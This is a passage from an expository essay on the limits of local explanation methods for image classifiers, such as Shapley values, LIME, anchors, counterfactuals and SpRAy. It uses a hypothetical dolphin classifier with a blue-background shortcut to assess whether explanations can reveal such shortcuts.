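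$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}.$$

The first class contains the models that match the prediction, and the second contains those that also match the explanation. For the stranded dolphin, the three classes contain sixteen, eight and four models.

An explanation can rule out some models and still be useless. The output of a decision tree, which sorts inputs by asking yes/no questions about single features, is flat except at its cut-off points, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient at $x_0$ is zero therefore rules out only the trees with a cut-off exactly at $x_0$. For this reason, Günther and colleagues consider behaviour on other inputs, drawn at random. They call an explanation *informative* if there is any chance that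 some model in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ produces a pattern of outputs on those inputs that no model in $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ does.

This criterion is easy to meet. An explanation meets it by determining the model's behaviour in a tiny region around $x_0$, provided that real inputs sometimes fall there, even if nobody wanted to know how the model behaves there. Among the sixteen classifiers, the explanation for the stranded dolphin is informative because it rules out "dolphin" for a cat on a beach, but it doesn't show whether the model would label empty sea "dolphin".

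### Which explanations pass

Günther and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation: gradients, Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals. An *anchor* is a rule, such as "the background is blue", that is supposed to keep the prediction the same. Its *precision* is the share of inputs obeying the rule that get the same prediction as $x_0$, and its *coverage* is the share of all inputs that obey it. A *counterfactual* is an altered input that gets a different prediction. In the table, the depth of a tree is the largest number of tests it applies to any input.

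| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with a limit on the gradient's size; all polynomials | functions whose gradient is limited in size and can't change quickly; polynomials of limited degree and coefficients |
| Shapley values | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor, precision below 100% | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
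| Anchor, precision 100% | | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | trees of any depth; all continuous functions | trees of limited depth; functions that can't change quickly, if the tool also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | | trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The proof for gradients is short. Let *g* be any model that agrees with the real model *f* at $x_0$, and take any random sample of other inputs. Draw a ball around $x_0$ small enough to contain none of them, and build a third model:

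$$\tilde g(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{within half the ball's radius of } x_0\\ g(x) & \text{outside the ball}\\ \text{a smooth join} & \text{in between.}\end{cases}$$

The new model has the same output and gradient as *f* at $x_0$, and it behaves exactly like *g* on the sample. So any pattern of outputs that was possible before the investigator saw the gradient is still possible afterwards.

Even when a function looks simple, its gradient at one point can be uninformative about the rest of it. If the investigator knows that the model is exactly linear, its output and gradient at one point determine it everywhere. But if the model also has wiggles too small to affect any output noticeably, the gradient is useless for this, because it may reflect only the wiggle at that point.

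Shapley values depend on much more of the model than a gradient does, but one fault can still cancel another's effect on them. When replacements come from the collection of 1,000 photos, the rare-trigger classifier's average output is 0.501 instead of 0.5, so the background's score differs slightly from 0. Suppose the classifier also wrongly rejects one particular dolphin photo elsewhere in the collection, and only that exact pairing of animal and background. The average then returns to 0.5 and the score to exactly 0. The proof for trees uses the same method, giving the tree arbitrary outputs in tiny boxes around the sampled inputs and then adjusting the output in an unrelated region until the average is right again.

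Günther and colleagues extend this to models that add up a separate function of each feature. Shapley values recover those functions' contributions exactly, so these models are the standard example of the method working well. If the functions can be trees of any depth, the scores are still uninformative about other inputs. Limiting the depth helps because a tree of depth *K* has at most $2^K$ end points, and a suitable sample can cover them all, leaving no part of the tree free to vary.

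More explanations don't rescue the investigator. For every "uninformative" entry in the table, Günther and colleagues prove the same for any finite number of explanations, since a thousand explanations can be satisfied by changing the model in a thousand tiny regions. (They exclude overlapping anchors, because two imperfect ones might together imply a perfect one.)

All this supports premise 1 for rich classes of model. It also applies to white-box tools, because gradients are normally computed from a model's internals and they fail as the other tools do.

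The definition also has a gap that matters for shortcuts, because it counts only behaviour on inputs like those in the data. Günther and colleagues give an example in which two features always take the same value, so all the data lie on the diagonal of a square. Shapley values are then uninformative even for fairly simple functions with a known average, because they depend on outputs for combinations that never occur in the data. For someone investigating the dolphin classifier, those combinations can be the important ones. If a collection contained no photos of empty sea, a tool that pasted empty segments onto blue backgrounds would still find the mixed classifier's fault, and that fault would appear on the survey plane's first flight.

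### Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals

The two exceptions in the table each guarantee the model's answer across a whole region. If an anchor is perfect, with a precision of 100%, the model gives the same answer for every input that obeys the rule. If a counterfactual is strictly the nearest one, the model gives the same answer throughout a ball around $x_0$, because no closer input changes it.

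Neither guarantee is easy to get. Practical software uses search heuristics to find counterfactuals, so it can't guarantee that the result is the nearest one. Sampling can't establish that an anchor is perfect. If 3,000 randomly chosen photos that obey a rule all get the same answer, one can be 95% confident that the rule's precision is above 99.9%, but by the theorem, an anchor with 99.9% precision is still uninformative about the rest of the model. Establishing 100% precision requires a proof about the model.

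A perfect anchor can also be true but unhelpful. For a photo of a dolphin at sea, the mixed classifier has two perfect anchors: "the background is blue", which covers 490 of the 1,000 photos, and "there is a dolphin's shape", which covers 500. The original anchors method selects for wide coverage, so it would report the shape, which covers ten more photos, and leave out the background shortcut.

### Certainty and high probability

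Under these theorems, evidence rules out a model only if the model contradicts it outright. Ordinary testing would also fail this strict standard. A rich class always contains a model that gets a thousand test photos right and the next photo wrong, so a thousand correct answers rule out no pattern of answers on new photos. Testing is still useful because random samples support statements about probability. Günther and colleagues leave a version of their theory based on high probability to future research.

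They consider explanations a useful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional unjustified conclusion may not do much harm. Explanations are a problem in high-risk uses, where the recipient expects to rely on them. A developer who notices a high score on blue water and looks for photos of empty sea is using the tool well, despite the theorems. But the theorems do undermine the decision of an investigator who signs the approval form after seeing only outlines highlighted.

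Some newer work does aim for guarantees that hold with high probability. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) proves one for simple linear explanations of single predictions. On Adult, a standard dataset, the theorem requires about $10^{11}$ samples, although about $10^3$ were enough in practice. The paper attributes most of the gap to the analysis, which has to cover every possible explanation with a set number of features and the worst-case shape of the problem. The impossibility theorems are also worst-case results, so explanations of actual trained models may well be better evidence than those theorems suggest.

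An explanation that holds only with high probability can miss a rare fault, though. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) studies a search for the features that best account for a model's decisions over all inputs. In its loan example, applicants with the same combination of income and debt, such as "high income, low debt", get consistent decisions. We can apply the idea to the mixed classifier by grouping the 1,000 photos by a feature and counting those that get their group's usual answer. The count is 980 when we group by background and 990 when we group by animal. Choosing the best single feature, the animal, would therefore give a global explanation that is 99% right but omits the shortcut. Grouping by both features gives 1,000 and reveals the rule.

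### Knowing that an image classifier is simple

According to the theorems, an explanation becomes informative once the investigator knows that the model is simple enough. Günther and colleagues prove this only for tabular data, such as the columns of a loan application. For images, they only observe that ordinary classifiers tend to have noisy gradients that nobody can interpret, while models trained to resist small changes to their input often have gradients that make sense to people. They also mention work on 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the distance the input moves, and which seem easier to explain. Whether the theorems account for these observations is an open question.

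A 1-Lipschitz guarantee, which limits the size of the gradient, would not help much with the dolphin classifier. The table shows that gradients are informative only if they also change slowly. The limit does make counterfactuals informative if the tool reports their scores, but only about a tiny region around each one. For example, a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If a counterfactual has a score of 0.8, where 0 is the boundary between "yes" and "no", every image within a distance of 0.8 must get the same answer. Spread evenly over the photo, that distance allows each value to change by about 0.002, or half of one brightness level on an ordinary screen. Turning sand into water is a far larger change, so the guarantee does not rule out a model with a blue-water rule.

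Assuming that the model is simple would help only if "simple" meant simple in terms of backgrounds and animals. The mixed classifier is extremely simple in those terms, since it is a tree with two questions. If the investigator knew that the model responded only to background and animal, the Shapley scores for one dolphin at sea would rule out all but two of the sixteen candidates, the mixed classifier and one other. For a trained network, though, the investigator would have to know that it responds to nothing else, which is itself a claim about the model's behaviour everywhere.

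A handful of explanations can't supply this knowledge. A developer can build a limit into the architecture or calculate one from the weights. Günther and colleagues also suggest supplying each gradient with a radius and a guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within it. They prove that this makes gradients informative even where plain ones are not. But no finite set of queries can establish such a guarantee for a rich class of models, because an exception could lie between the inputs tested. So if the claim has to be certain and the model could be almost anything, some information must come from the model's design or internals. This is the best support the theory gives to the dolphin argument's conclusion.

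How rich the class needs to be is a matter of judgement. The proofs rely on models with patches in exactly the right places, and training might almost never produce those. If the class included only models that training plausibly produces, it would be smaller, and explanations might then be informative. It would still have to include the mixed classifier, because training favours models that use blue when 96% of the dolphins in the collection are at sea. The theory therefore makes it easy to accept that premise 2 can hold, but experiments are needed to show how often it does.

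### Attribution scores and coin flips

In earlier work, *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about attribution scores, for a narrower question. They consider methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and a baseline output. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a white-box method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one.

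The scores may be no better than a random guess for deciding whether a model has a certain property, such as responding to a small change in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this for moderately rich classes of model, a condition that neural networks easily meet. In the worst case, any test based on the scores raises false alarms at least as often as it detects the property. The result also covers the search for spurious features, such as the background colour in the dolphin example.

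For an image of a dolphin at sea, the mixed classifier and the classifier that needs both blue water and a dolphin get the same Shapley scores. If the dolphin were removed, only the mixed classifier would still output "dolphin". A test for this behaviour that uses only the scores must give the same result for both classifiers, so it can flag the first only by wrongly flagging the second.

Covering the dolphin and running the model once would settle the matter. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend much the same: decide exactly what you want to know about the model, then query it repeatedly to find out. Their remedy uses only inputs and outputs, so their theorem is an argument against one way of summarising a model's behaviour and not against black-box access. It also doesn't apply to every black-box tool, since occlusion and default LIME aren't complete. (That doesn't make them reliable, only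 outside this particular proof.)

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls its impossibility result "significantly bleaker" than that of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it needs only one group of correlated features and very simple functions, whereas theirs assumes functions with many separate linear pieces. The two results concern different failures. *Sum-of-Parts* shows that one score per feature can't represent certain simple functions, much as LIME's formula couldn't fit "*b* or *s*". It proposes scoring groups of features together instead. For the dolphin at sea, a group containing both segments would get the full score of 1, and the investigator could see that neither segment was necessary alone.

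### The cost of checking an explanation

The explanations so far have been honest, but a company that explains its own model's decisions might give dishonest ones. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) asks whether the people who receive such explanations could pool them to check for this. In the paper's setup, an auditor sees a random set of inputs, with the model's answer and the company's explanation for each, but can't run the model on any other input.

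Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat an explanation as a region around the input together with a simple rule that is supposed to reproduce the model's answers there. To check it, the auditor finds other inputs in the region and counts how often the rule gets them wrong. This works only if enough inputs fall there. Let *λ* be the share of the data in the smallest region that any explanation covers. They prove that the number of inputs the auditor needs grows roughly as 1/*λ*. With too few, every auditing method misjudges some model and set of explanations at least a third of the time. They also give a method that succeeds with roughly 1/*λ* inputs, multiplied by factors for the accuracy required. If each explanation covers a thousandth of the data, an audit may take many thousands of inputs, and if each covers a billionth, it may take many billions.

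The main example suggests that the regions where an explanation applies can be extremely small. The data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite answer on the middle one. The explanation for a point on the outer sphere is a linear rule that applies within a ball around that point. A large ball contains curved pieces of several spheres, which no flat boundary separates well. In *d* dimensions, the rule either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data. This limit is a third of the data in two dimensions, about 1 part in 20,000 in ten dimensions, and about $6\times10^{-48}$ in a hundred.

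The example is designed to make the point, since the gaps between the spheres depend on the number of dimensions. For images, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg offer arguments but no measurements. They say a saliency map is so specific to its photo that the linear rule it implies would hardly work on any other natural image. Anchors for images cover photos with pieces of other photos pasted in, which almost never occur in real data. Shapley values don't fit their framework, because it is unclear which region a Shapley explanation covers.

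Explanations cover small regions for good reasons. In the experiments in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, the guarantees and the measured accuracy improved as the neighbourhood shrank, except on one dataset where the model had little local structure to find. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) derives that, for a fixed number of dimensions, the complexity needed for an accurate local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between how fast the model can change and the error allowed. The complexity needed for a global explanation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A local explanation can be short and accurate because it covers so little, but this is also why it takes so much work to check.

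Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor would need more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or its training data. Later work suggests that the parameters alone might not be enough. In *Learning Conditional Averages*, Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) study how to estimate a model's average answer in the neighbourhood of each input, a task that includes auditing anchors. They find that the data needed depends on how many inputs one can choose so that none lies in another's neighbourhood. An audit therefore needs more data when there are many small, separate regions, as in the earlier result. The task can be hard even if the learner knows the model completely, because the average also depends on how often each kind of input occurs in the neighbourhood, and the weights don't show, for example, how many photos of empty sea there are.

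These results are about checking explanations, which is different from finding shortcuts. Suppose the company explains the classifier's decision on each photo of a stranded dolphin with the rule "a dolphin on a background that isn't blue gets the answer 'dolphin'". The rule covers 20 of the 1,000 photos and is always right. An auditor with a few thousand decisions could confirm it and still know nothing about the blue-water rule, which no explanation mentioned. But an investigator who can run the classifier can find the shortcut without waiting for the right photo, by removing the dolphin from one photo and painting the background blue.

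## Whether many local explanations add up to a global one

An investigator who already suspects the background colour can easily test it by painting one background blue. Someone without that suspicion would more naturally explain many photos and combine the results. Premise 3 of the dolphin argument is that the chosen photos may leave out a context in which the model behaves differently. Günther and colleagues proved that, for rich classes of model, no finite number of explanations can rule this out with certainty. A large enough random sample can still make it unlikely.

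### How many photos it takes

Suppose a context occurs in a share *p* of all photos and the investigator draws *n* photos at random. Each draw misses the context with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of meeting the context at least once, that number has to be 0.05 or less, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

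| Context | Share of photos | Photos needed for a 95% chance | Chance of meeting it in 50 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue background | 49% | 5 | almost 100% |
| Blue background, no dolphin | 1% | 299 | 39.5% |
| Rare trigger colour | 0.1% | 2,995 | 4.9% |

Fifty explanations are already a lot for one person to read carefully. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people, each reader saw six or ten at a time. A random set of ten photos has about a 10% chance of including a blue scene without a dolphin and about a 1% chance of including the trigger colour.

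The formula assumes that the photos come from wherever the model will be used. In the archive of strandings, *p* is zero for blue backgrounds, so no value of *n* is large enough. Blue scenes without a dolphin make up 95% of the survey plane's photos, but an investigator who sampled from the old test collection would have thought them rare.

A reader who meets a context may still miss the shortcut in it. If the reader notices it with probability *q*, the number of photos needed rises to about 3/(*pq*), so a reader who would spot the trigger half the time needs about 6,000 photos. The value of *q* depends heavily on the tool. With LIME's default replacement colours, every score on a sea photo is 0, so three thousand such explanations reveal no more than one. With grey occlusion, a photo of empty sea is easy to read because the whole score falls on the water, but for a dolphin at sea both scores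 are 0, and the reader has to work out why.

If the photos have labels, explaining the model's mistakes first takes much less work. The mixed classifier's ten mistakes are all blue scenes without a dolphin, so a single explanation might be enough to reveal the shortcut. This works only if the collection contains photos on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and a collection with a strong shortcut will have few or none.

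### Choosing which explanations to read

A computer can explain a model's predictions for thousands of photos, but people have time to read only some of those explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore designed SP-LIME, a companion to LIME that explains every input in a collection and then picks a few for them to read.

It stores the sizes of the LIME coefficients in a table *W*, with one row per input and one column per feature. Each feature *j* gets an importance, $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$, which is larger if the feature matters to many inputs. SP-LIME then looks for the set *V* of at most *B* inputs with the greatest coverage:

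$$\max_{|V|\le B}\; c(V), \qquad c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf 1[\text{some } i\in V \text{ has } W_{ij}>0]\; I_j.$$

Each feature counts toward coverage only once, however many of the chosen explanations include it, so an explanation that repeats another adds nothing. Finding the best set of inputs is computationally hard in general, so SP-LIME adds one input at a time, always the one that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

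Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on text. They trained one classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94.0% on held-out posts, partly by using email headers and the names of frequent posters. A second classifier, trained on a cleaned version of the data, scored 88.6%. But on web pages about the two subjects, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. A developer choosing by test accuracy would therefore have picked the worse model. Readers recruited online, 100 for each condition, saw explanations from both classifiers and had to say which would do better in the real world. They did this well even when the posts were chosen at random, and considerably better when SP-LIME chose them.

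The method doesn't transfer directly to photos. The word "Posting" is the same feature in every document, but the seventeenth patch of one photo doesn't correspond to the seventeenth patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as colour, but left the problem for future work.

Suppose somebody has solved it, so that the columns of *W* are "dolphin's shape" and one column for each background colour, and the scores come from grey replacement with equal weights. For the rare-trigger classifier, shape scores 1 on 500 photos, so its importance is √500, or about 22. The trigger colour scores 1 on a single photo, so its importance is 1. SP-LIME picks a dolphin photo first and the trigger photo second, because after the first pick no other photo adds anything. The investigator would find the fault after reading two explanations instead of about 3,000.

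Real explanations are much noisier than that. A trained model gives small scores to many harmless features, and any that appeared with a similar score in several photos would come before a colour that appeared in only one. The trigger photo also has to be in the collection.

SP-LIME does surprisingly badly on the mixed classifier, which ought to be the easier case, because it chooses photos to cover individual features and the fault lies in how the classifier combines them. A dolphin at sea scores 0.5 for blue and 0.5 for shape. The reader sees two equal scores, which a classifier that needs both blue water and a dolphin would also produce. Since that one photo covers both features, no other photo can add to the coverage, including the photos of empty sea, where the fault is obvious.

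### Sorting explanations into groups

Another approach is to have a computer group similar explanations and a person inspect each group. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, called their version spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.)

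1. Make a heatmap for every photo of interest, for example all those of horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most like it, and use spectral clustering to find groups with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Look at the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links. A large jump from one eigenvalue to the next suggests that the groups are well separated, and its position suggests how many there are.
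5. Show the groups to a person, usually with a two-dimensional map on which similar heatmaps lie close together.

The researchers applied this to PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photos, and to a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image model that isn't a neural network. The classifier's heatmaps for "horse" fell into four groups. In one, it relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other equestrian surroundings. In the remaining two, it relied on a source tag, a small line of copyright text that appears in about a fifth of the horse photos. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

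So premise 2 of the dolphin argument holds for at least one trained model, which used the tag in photos that had one and riders or hurdles in the others. The model doesn't exactly match "*B* or *S*", because once the tag was removed from a photo, the horse in it was no longer enough for the model to classify it as a horse.

The tag is weaker evidence for clustering than it looks. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe seeing it in individual heatmaps before clustering, and if one horse photo in five has a tag, 14 random explanations have a 95% chance of including one. Their finding about aeroplanes is more impressive. A neural network needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of each photo, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Using SpRAy, the researchers found a group of photos that the network recognised by this border. They had missed this when they inspected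 heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, which suggests that they had seen the border without recognising it as a shortcut.

The heatmaps behind these results came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which isn't a black-box tool because it needs access to the model's internals. It starts with the model's output and divides it among the components of each earlier layer, according to how much each contributed, until it reaches the pixels. The clustering takes only heatmaps as input, so it doesn't need that access and could use occlusion maps instead.

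Grouping would work well on the dolphin table. With replacements from random photos, the mixed classifier's Shapley scores take four distinct pairs of values, one for each row of the table, and the ten photos of empty sea form their own small group. The shape-only classifier produces two groups. But these scores are calculated after the background of each photo has been identified, whereas a heatmap only gives scores by position. The horse tag formed two groups, one for upright photos and one for wide ones, presumably because it appeared in a different place in each. Open water surrounds the animal wherever it is in the photo, so heatmaps that highlight water may look much less alike than heatmaps that highlight a tag in the corner.

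An independent test gives reason to worry about small groups in particular. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, built collections of 1,000 images in which the shortcut agreed with the label 98% of the time. This left groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, almost the same as in the dolphin table. They then checked how well SpRAy could recover the groups:

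- The easiest images showed a small square on a plain background, and the shortcut was the background's brightness. SpRAy picked out 10 images for one rare group, all correctly, and 11 for the other, of which 9 were right.
- For photos of smiling and unsmiling faces, the shortcut was how solid a watermark looked. SpRAy picked out 30 images for one rare group, but only 6 belonged there. For the other it got 7 out of 12.
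- For hair colour, where the shortcut was the person's gender, it produced no usable groups at all.

Even for the good results, Delzer and Bender had to draw the group boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps, because standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) had proposed using SpRAy this way. Delzer and Bender also tried many settings and already knew about the shortcut. They doubt that somebody who didn't know about it could have got the same groups.

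Delzer and Bender asked SpRAy to label every image correctly, which is harder than alerting somebody to a problem. SpRAy also found patterns they hadn't planned. Some tissue images had a black bar across them, and the hair-colour photos often grouped by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender treat these patterns as distractions from the planted shortcuts, and for their purpose they were. But a group defined by background colour would be very useful to someone investigating the dolphin classifier.

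Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, give a different reason for grouping: averaging heatmaps over a whole dataset can hide patterns found in only part of it. One of their five datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds and is about as close to the dolphin example as a standard dataset gets. They trained models on a version in which 98% of the birds had the expected background. For each test image, they compared the model's heatmap with heatmaps from two other models, one trained to recognise the background and one trained on balanced data, then grouped the results.

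The groups helped locate errors. Across the datasets, the fifth of the images ranked riskiest using the groups contained substantially more than a fifth of the mistakes. On Waterbirds, the evidence for the bird was in the middle of the picture and the evidence for the shortcut was spread out, as expected of a background. But someone has to name the suspected shortcut to train the model that recognises it, and the main results again use heatmaps from the model's internals. The method can therefore show where a known shortcut operates, but the dolphin investigator needs more than that.

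Grouping a network's internal activations directly can also work. In *Cluster Paths* (2025), most training photos of cats had a red patch and most photos of dogs had a blue one, and the groups split almost entirely by patch colour. But the patch was on 90% of the photos, so this result is little evidence of whether white-box grouping is better at finding a group that makes up only 1% of the photos.

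The best evidence that local black-box explanations can be combined into a global one comes from work on audio classifiers. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) split each clip into 0.1-second pieces, silenced different combinations of them and recorded the classifier's output. They then kept the most important 10% of the clip and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models described what remained, and a text model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips per class into five recurring concepts. They kept a concept if at least three of the six audio models supported it. The procedure doesn't use the classifier's internals.

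They trained classifiers on five pairs of sounds that often occur together, such as applause with laughter. Four of the five classifiers performed worse when the second sound was absent, which showed that they had learned to rely on it. For three of these, the procedure clearly revealed the shortcut by producing the concepts "laughter", "male speech" and "speaking", none of which appeared for classifiers trained without the accompanying sound. The fourth used wind to detect birds, but the procedure produced only "continuous sound", which might still prompt somebody to listen to the clips. The fifth had not learned to use a clock to detect dogs, and no clock appeared among its concepts.

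That is a global claim about a whole class, built from local black-box explanations, and it was mostly right. But every clip chosen for the target class contained the shortcut. If only 1% had contained it, a random sample of 30 clips would have included it only 26% of the time. The procedure also requires concepts to recur in several clips, and the chance of getting even two clips with the shortcut is under 4%. This requirement helps filter out mistakes, since the audio models sometimes detected an explosion in ordinary applause, but it would also filter out a rare trigger.

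### Averaging Shapley values

The most common way to combine explanations is also the simplest. Take the Shapley score of feature *i* on each of *n* inputs, ignore the sign and average:

$$\bar\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\phi_i(x_k)\right|.$$

Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten recent scientific papers that rank features in this way, including one on wastewater treatment that chose 4 of 32 variables for a closer look. Here are the averages over the 1,000 test photos, with both replacement segments taken from one random photo:

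| Model | Background | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Shape-only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mixed (blue or shape) | 0.245 | 0.255 |
| Needs both (blue and shape) | 0.255 | 0.245 |
| Rare-trigger | 0.0015 | 0.4995 |

The average shows that the mixed classifier uses the background, and an investigator who saw the background's average score of 0.245 would not approve the classifier. The average doesn't show how the classifier uses the background, since the classifier with the opposite fault gets nearly the same numbers. For the rare-trigger classifier, the background's average score of 0.0015 looks negligible beside the animal's. Half of that 0.0015 comes from a single photo, on which the background scored 0.749.

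A low average can be even more misleading. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a feature can score exactly 0 on every real data point even though the model clearly depends on it. In their main example, the data have two features and all lie on a ring. The model's output varies with both features around the ring, yet one feature's Shapley score is 0 at every point. This can happen because many of the feature combinations the tool tests lie off the ring, where there are no data, and the model's outputs there can take whatever values bring the score to 0.

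A ring of four points is enough to check this by hand. Suppose real data occur only at the left, right, top and bottom of a three-by-three grid, equally often. The model's outputs are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | −3 (no data) | 0 | 3 (no data) |
| **Middle** | 1 | 0 (no data) | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −3 (no data) | 0 | 3 (no data) |

Horizontal position matters, because the output is 1 at the left-hand point and −1 at the right-hand point, which are at the same height. Yet its Shapley score at the left-hand point is 0. The average output over the real data is 0. If the tool keeps the horizontal position and draws the height from the data, the output is −3 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of −1. If it keeps the height and draws the horizontal position, the average is 0. The score is therefore ½(−1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0. The right-hand point works the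 same way with the signs reversed, and at the top and bottom points every term is 0. The average score is therefore 0, however many of these points are explained.

Nobody trained this model, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found theirs with an optimisation program searching for such cases. I don't expect ordinary training to produce an exact cancellation. But the example shows that a zero on all the data does not prove a feature irrelevant.

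### Shuffling the columns

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose a remedy that is easy to carry out. They shuffle each feature's column in the data table separately, then average the Shapley scores over the shuffled rows. Shuffling adds the corners of the small grid to the inputs being explained. At the top left, the score for horizontal position is ½(−1 − 0) + ½(−3 − 0) = −2, so the average is no longer 0. They also prove that if a feature scores 0 on every combination that shuffling can produce, the model ignores it on all of them.

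The proof also extends to averages that are small but not zero. Suppose the model has *d* features and its outputs lie between 0 and 1. If the shuffled average for one feature is at most *ε*, then some model that ignores that feature differs from the real one by a mean squared error of less than *d*²*ε*. A similar result covers KernelSHAP, the usual software for estimating Shapley values, with an extra term for its estimation error.

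A rare fault is still possible when the mean error is small. After shuffling, the rare-trigger classifier's background averages about 0.001, so the theorem guarantees that there is a model that ignores the background and has an error below 0.004. The shape-only classifier is such a model, and it disagrees with the rare-trigger classifier on only 0.05% of the shuffled photos, but those are the photos where the fault appears. The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of features grows. For a photo cut into 100 patches, *d*² is 10,000, so the theorem is useful only if the average is below 0.0001.

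Shuffling helps a great deal with the mixed classifier. If backgrounds and animals are paired at random, 49% of the photos have a blue background and half of those have no dolphin, so blue scenes without a dolphin rise from 1% of the photos to 24.5%. An investigator then needs 11 random photos, not 299, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In the earlier calculation for a dolphin on sand, shuffling changed only the replacement values the tool tried. Here it also changes which photos the investigator sees.

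The columns of an image dataset are individual pixels, so no single column holds a photo's background. Shuffling each column separately would build each image from pixels of many different photos, producing coloured noise with neither a blue background nor a dolphin in it. No fixed set of pixels could be treated as the background either, because the animal is in a different place in each photo.

Shuffling backgrounds requires cutting out the animals and pasting them onto other scenes. Achara and colleagues made their Waterbirds images this way, using bird outlines that came with the original photos. Without such outlines, the investigator needs a program that can find the animal. Reusing the old background also requires filling the hole the animal leaves. The edges of the cut-out may affect the model's prediction.

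Cutting and pasting also requires someone to decide to separate the animal from the background. That takes a much weaker suspicion than "the model relies on blue", because the blue backgrounds are already in the collection. But it would not have led anyone to the copyright tag, which is part of neither the animal nor the background. Shuffling the backgrounds also doesn't make the trigger colour more common, so it still appears behind only one animal in a thousand.

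## Experiments on finding shortcuts nobody has been told about

The number of explanations an investigator needs depends partly on *q*, the chance that a reader recognises a shortcut when an explanation shows it. We can't measure *q* for the dolphin classifier because it is imaginary, but several groups have measured something close to it by training models with a deliberate fault and showing people explanations of them.

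### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2016, in the paper that introduced LIME. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. They said whether they trusted it to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent judges decided whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

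| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The ten photos were unusually helpful because they included a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The rule "snow means wolf" fits all ten answers, while "it recognises the animal" fits only eight, so the photos alone were enough to tell the two rules apart. Twelve students mentioned snow before they had seen any explanation, although all of them had other guesses too.

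An investigator can't count on having such a set because test data often contain the same shortcut as the training data, as Delzer and Bender point out. If somebody drew ten photos at random from the collection of 1,000 to study the model that uses blue alone, the chance of getting both a dolphin on another background and a blue scene without a dolphin would be under 2%.

The experiment also had no group that looked at the photos twice without explanations. Some students may have noticed the snow on a second look, or taken the repeated questions as a hint.

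A larger follow-up, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), dealt with this problem by giving different people different explanations. It divided 242 participants among eight conditions. They saw five photos at a time with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new photos without any explanations. After three rounds, people who had seen only the answers predicted 62.9% correctly. Those who had also seen occlusion maps got 78.1%, and those who had seen maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, got 84.1%. Another group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of each photo without using the model. They got 61.4%, so the benefit didn't come just from seeing a heat map.

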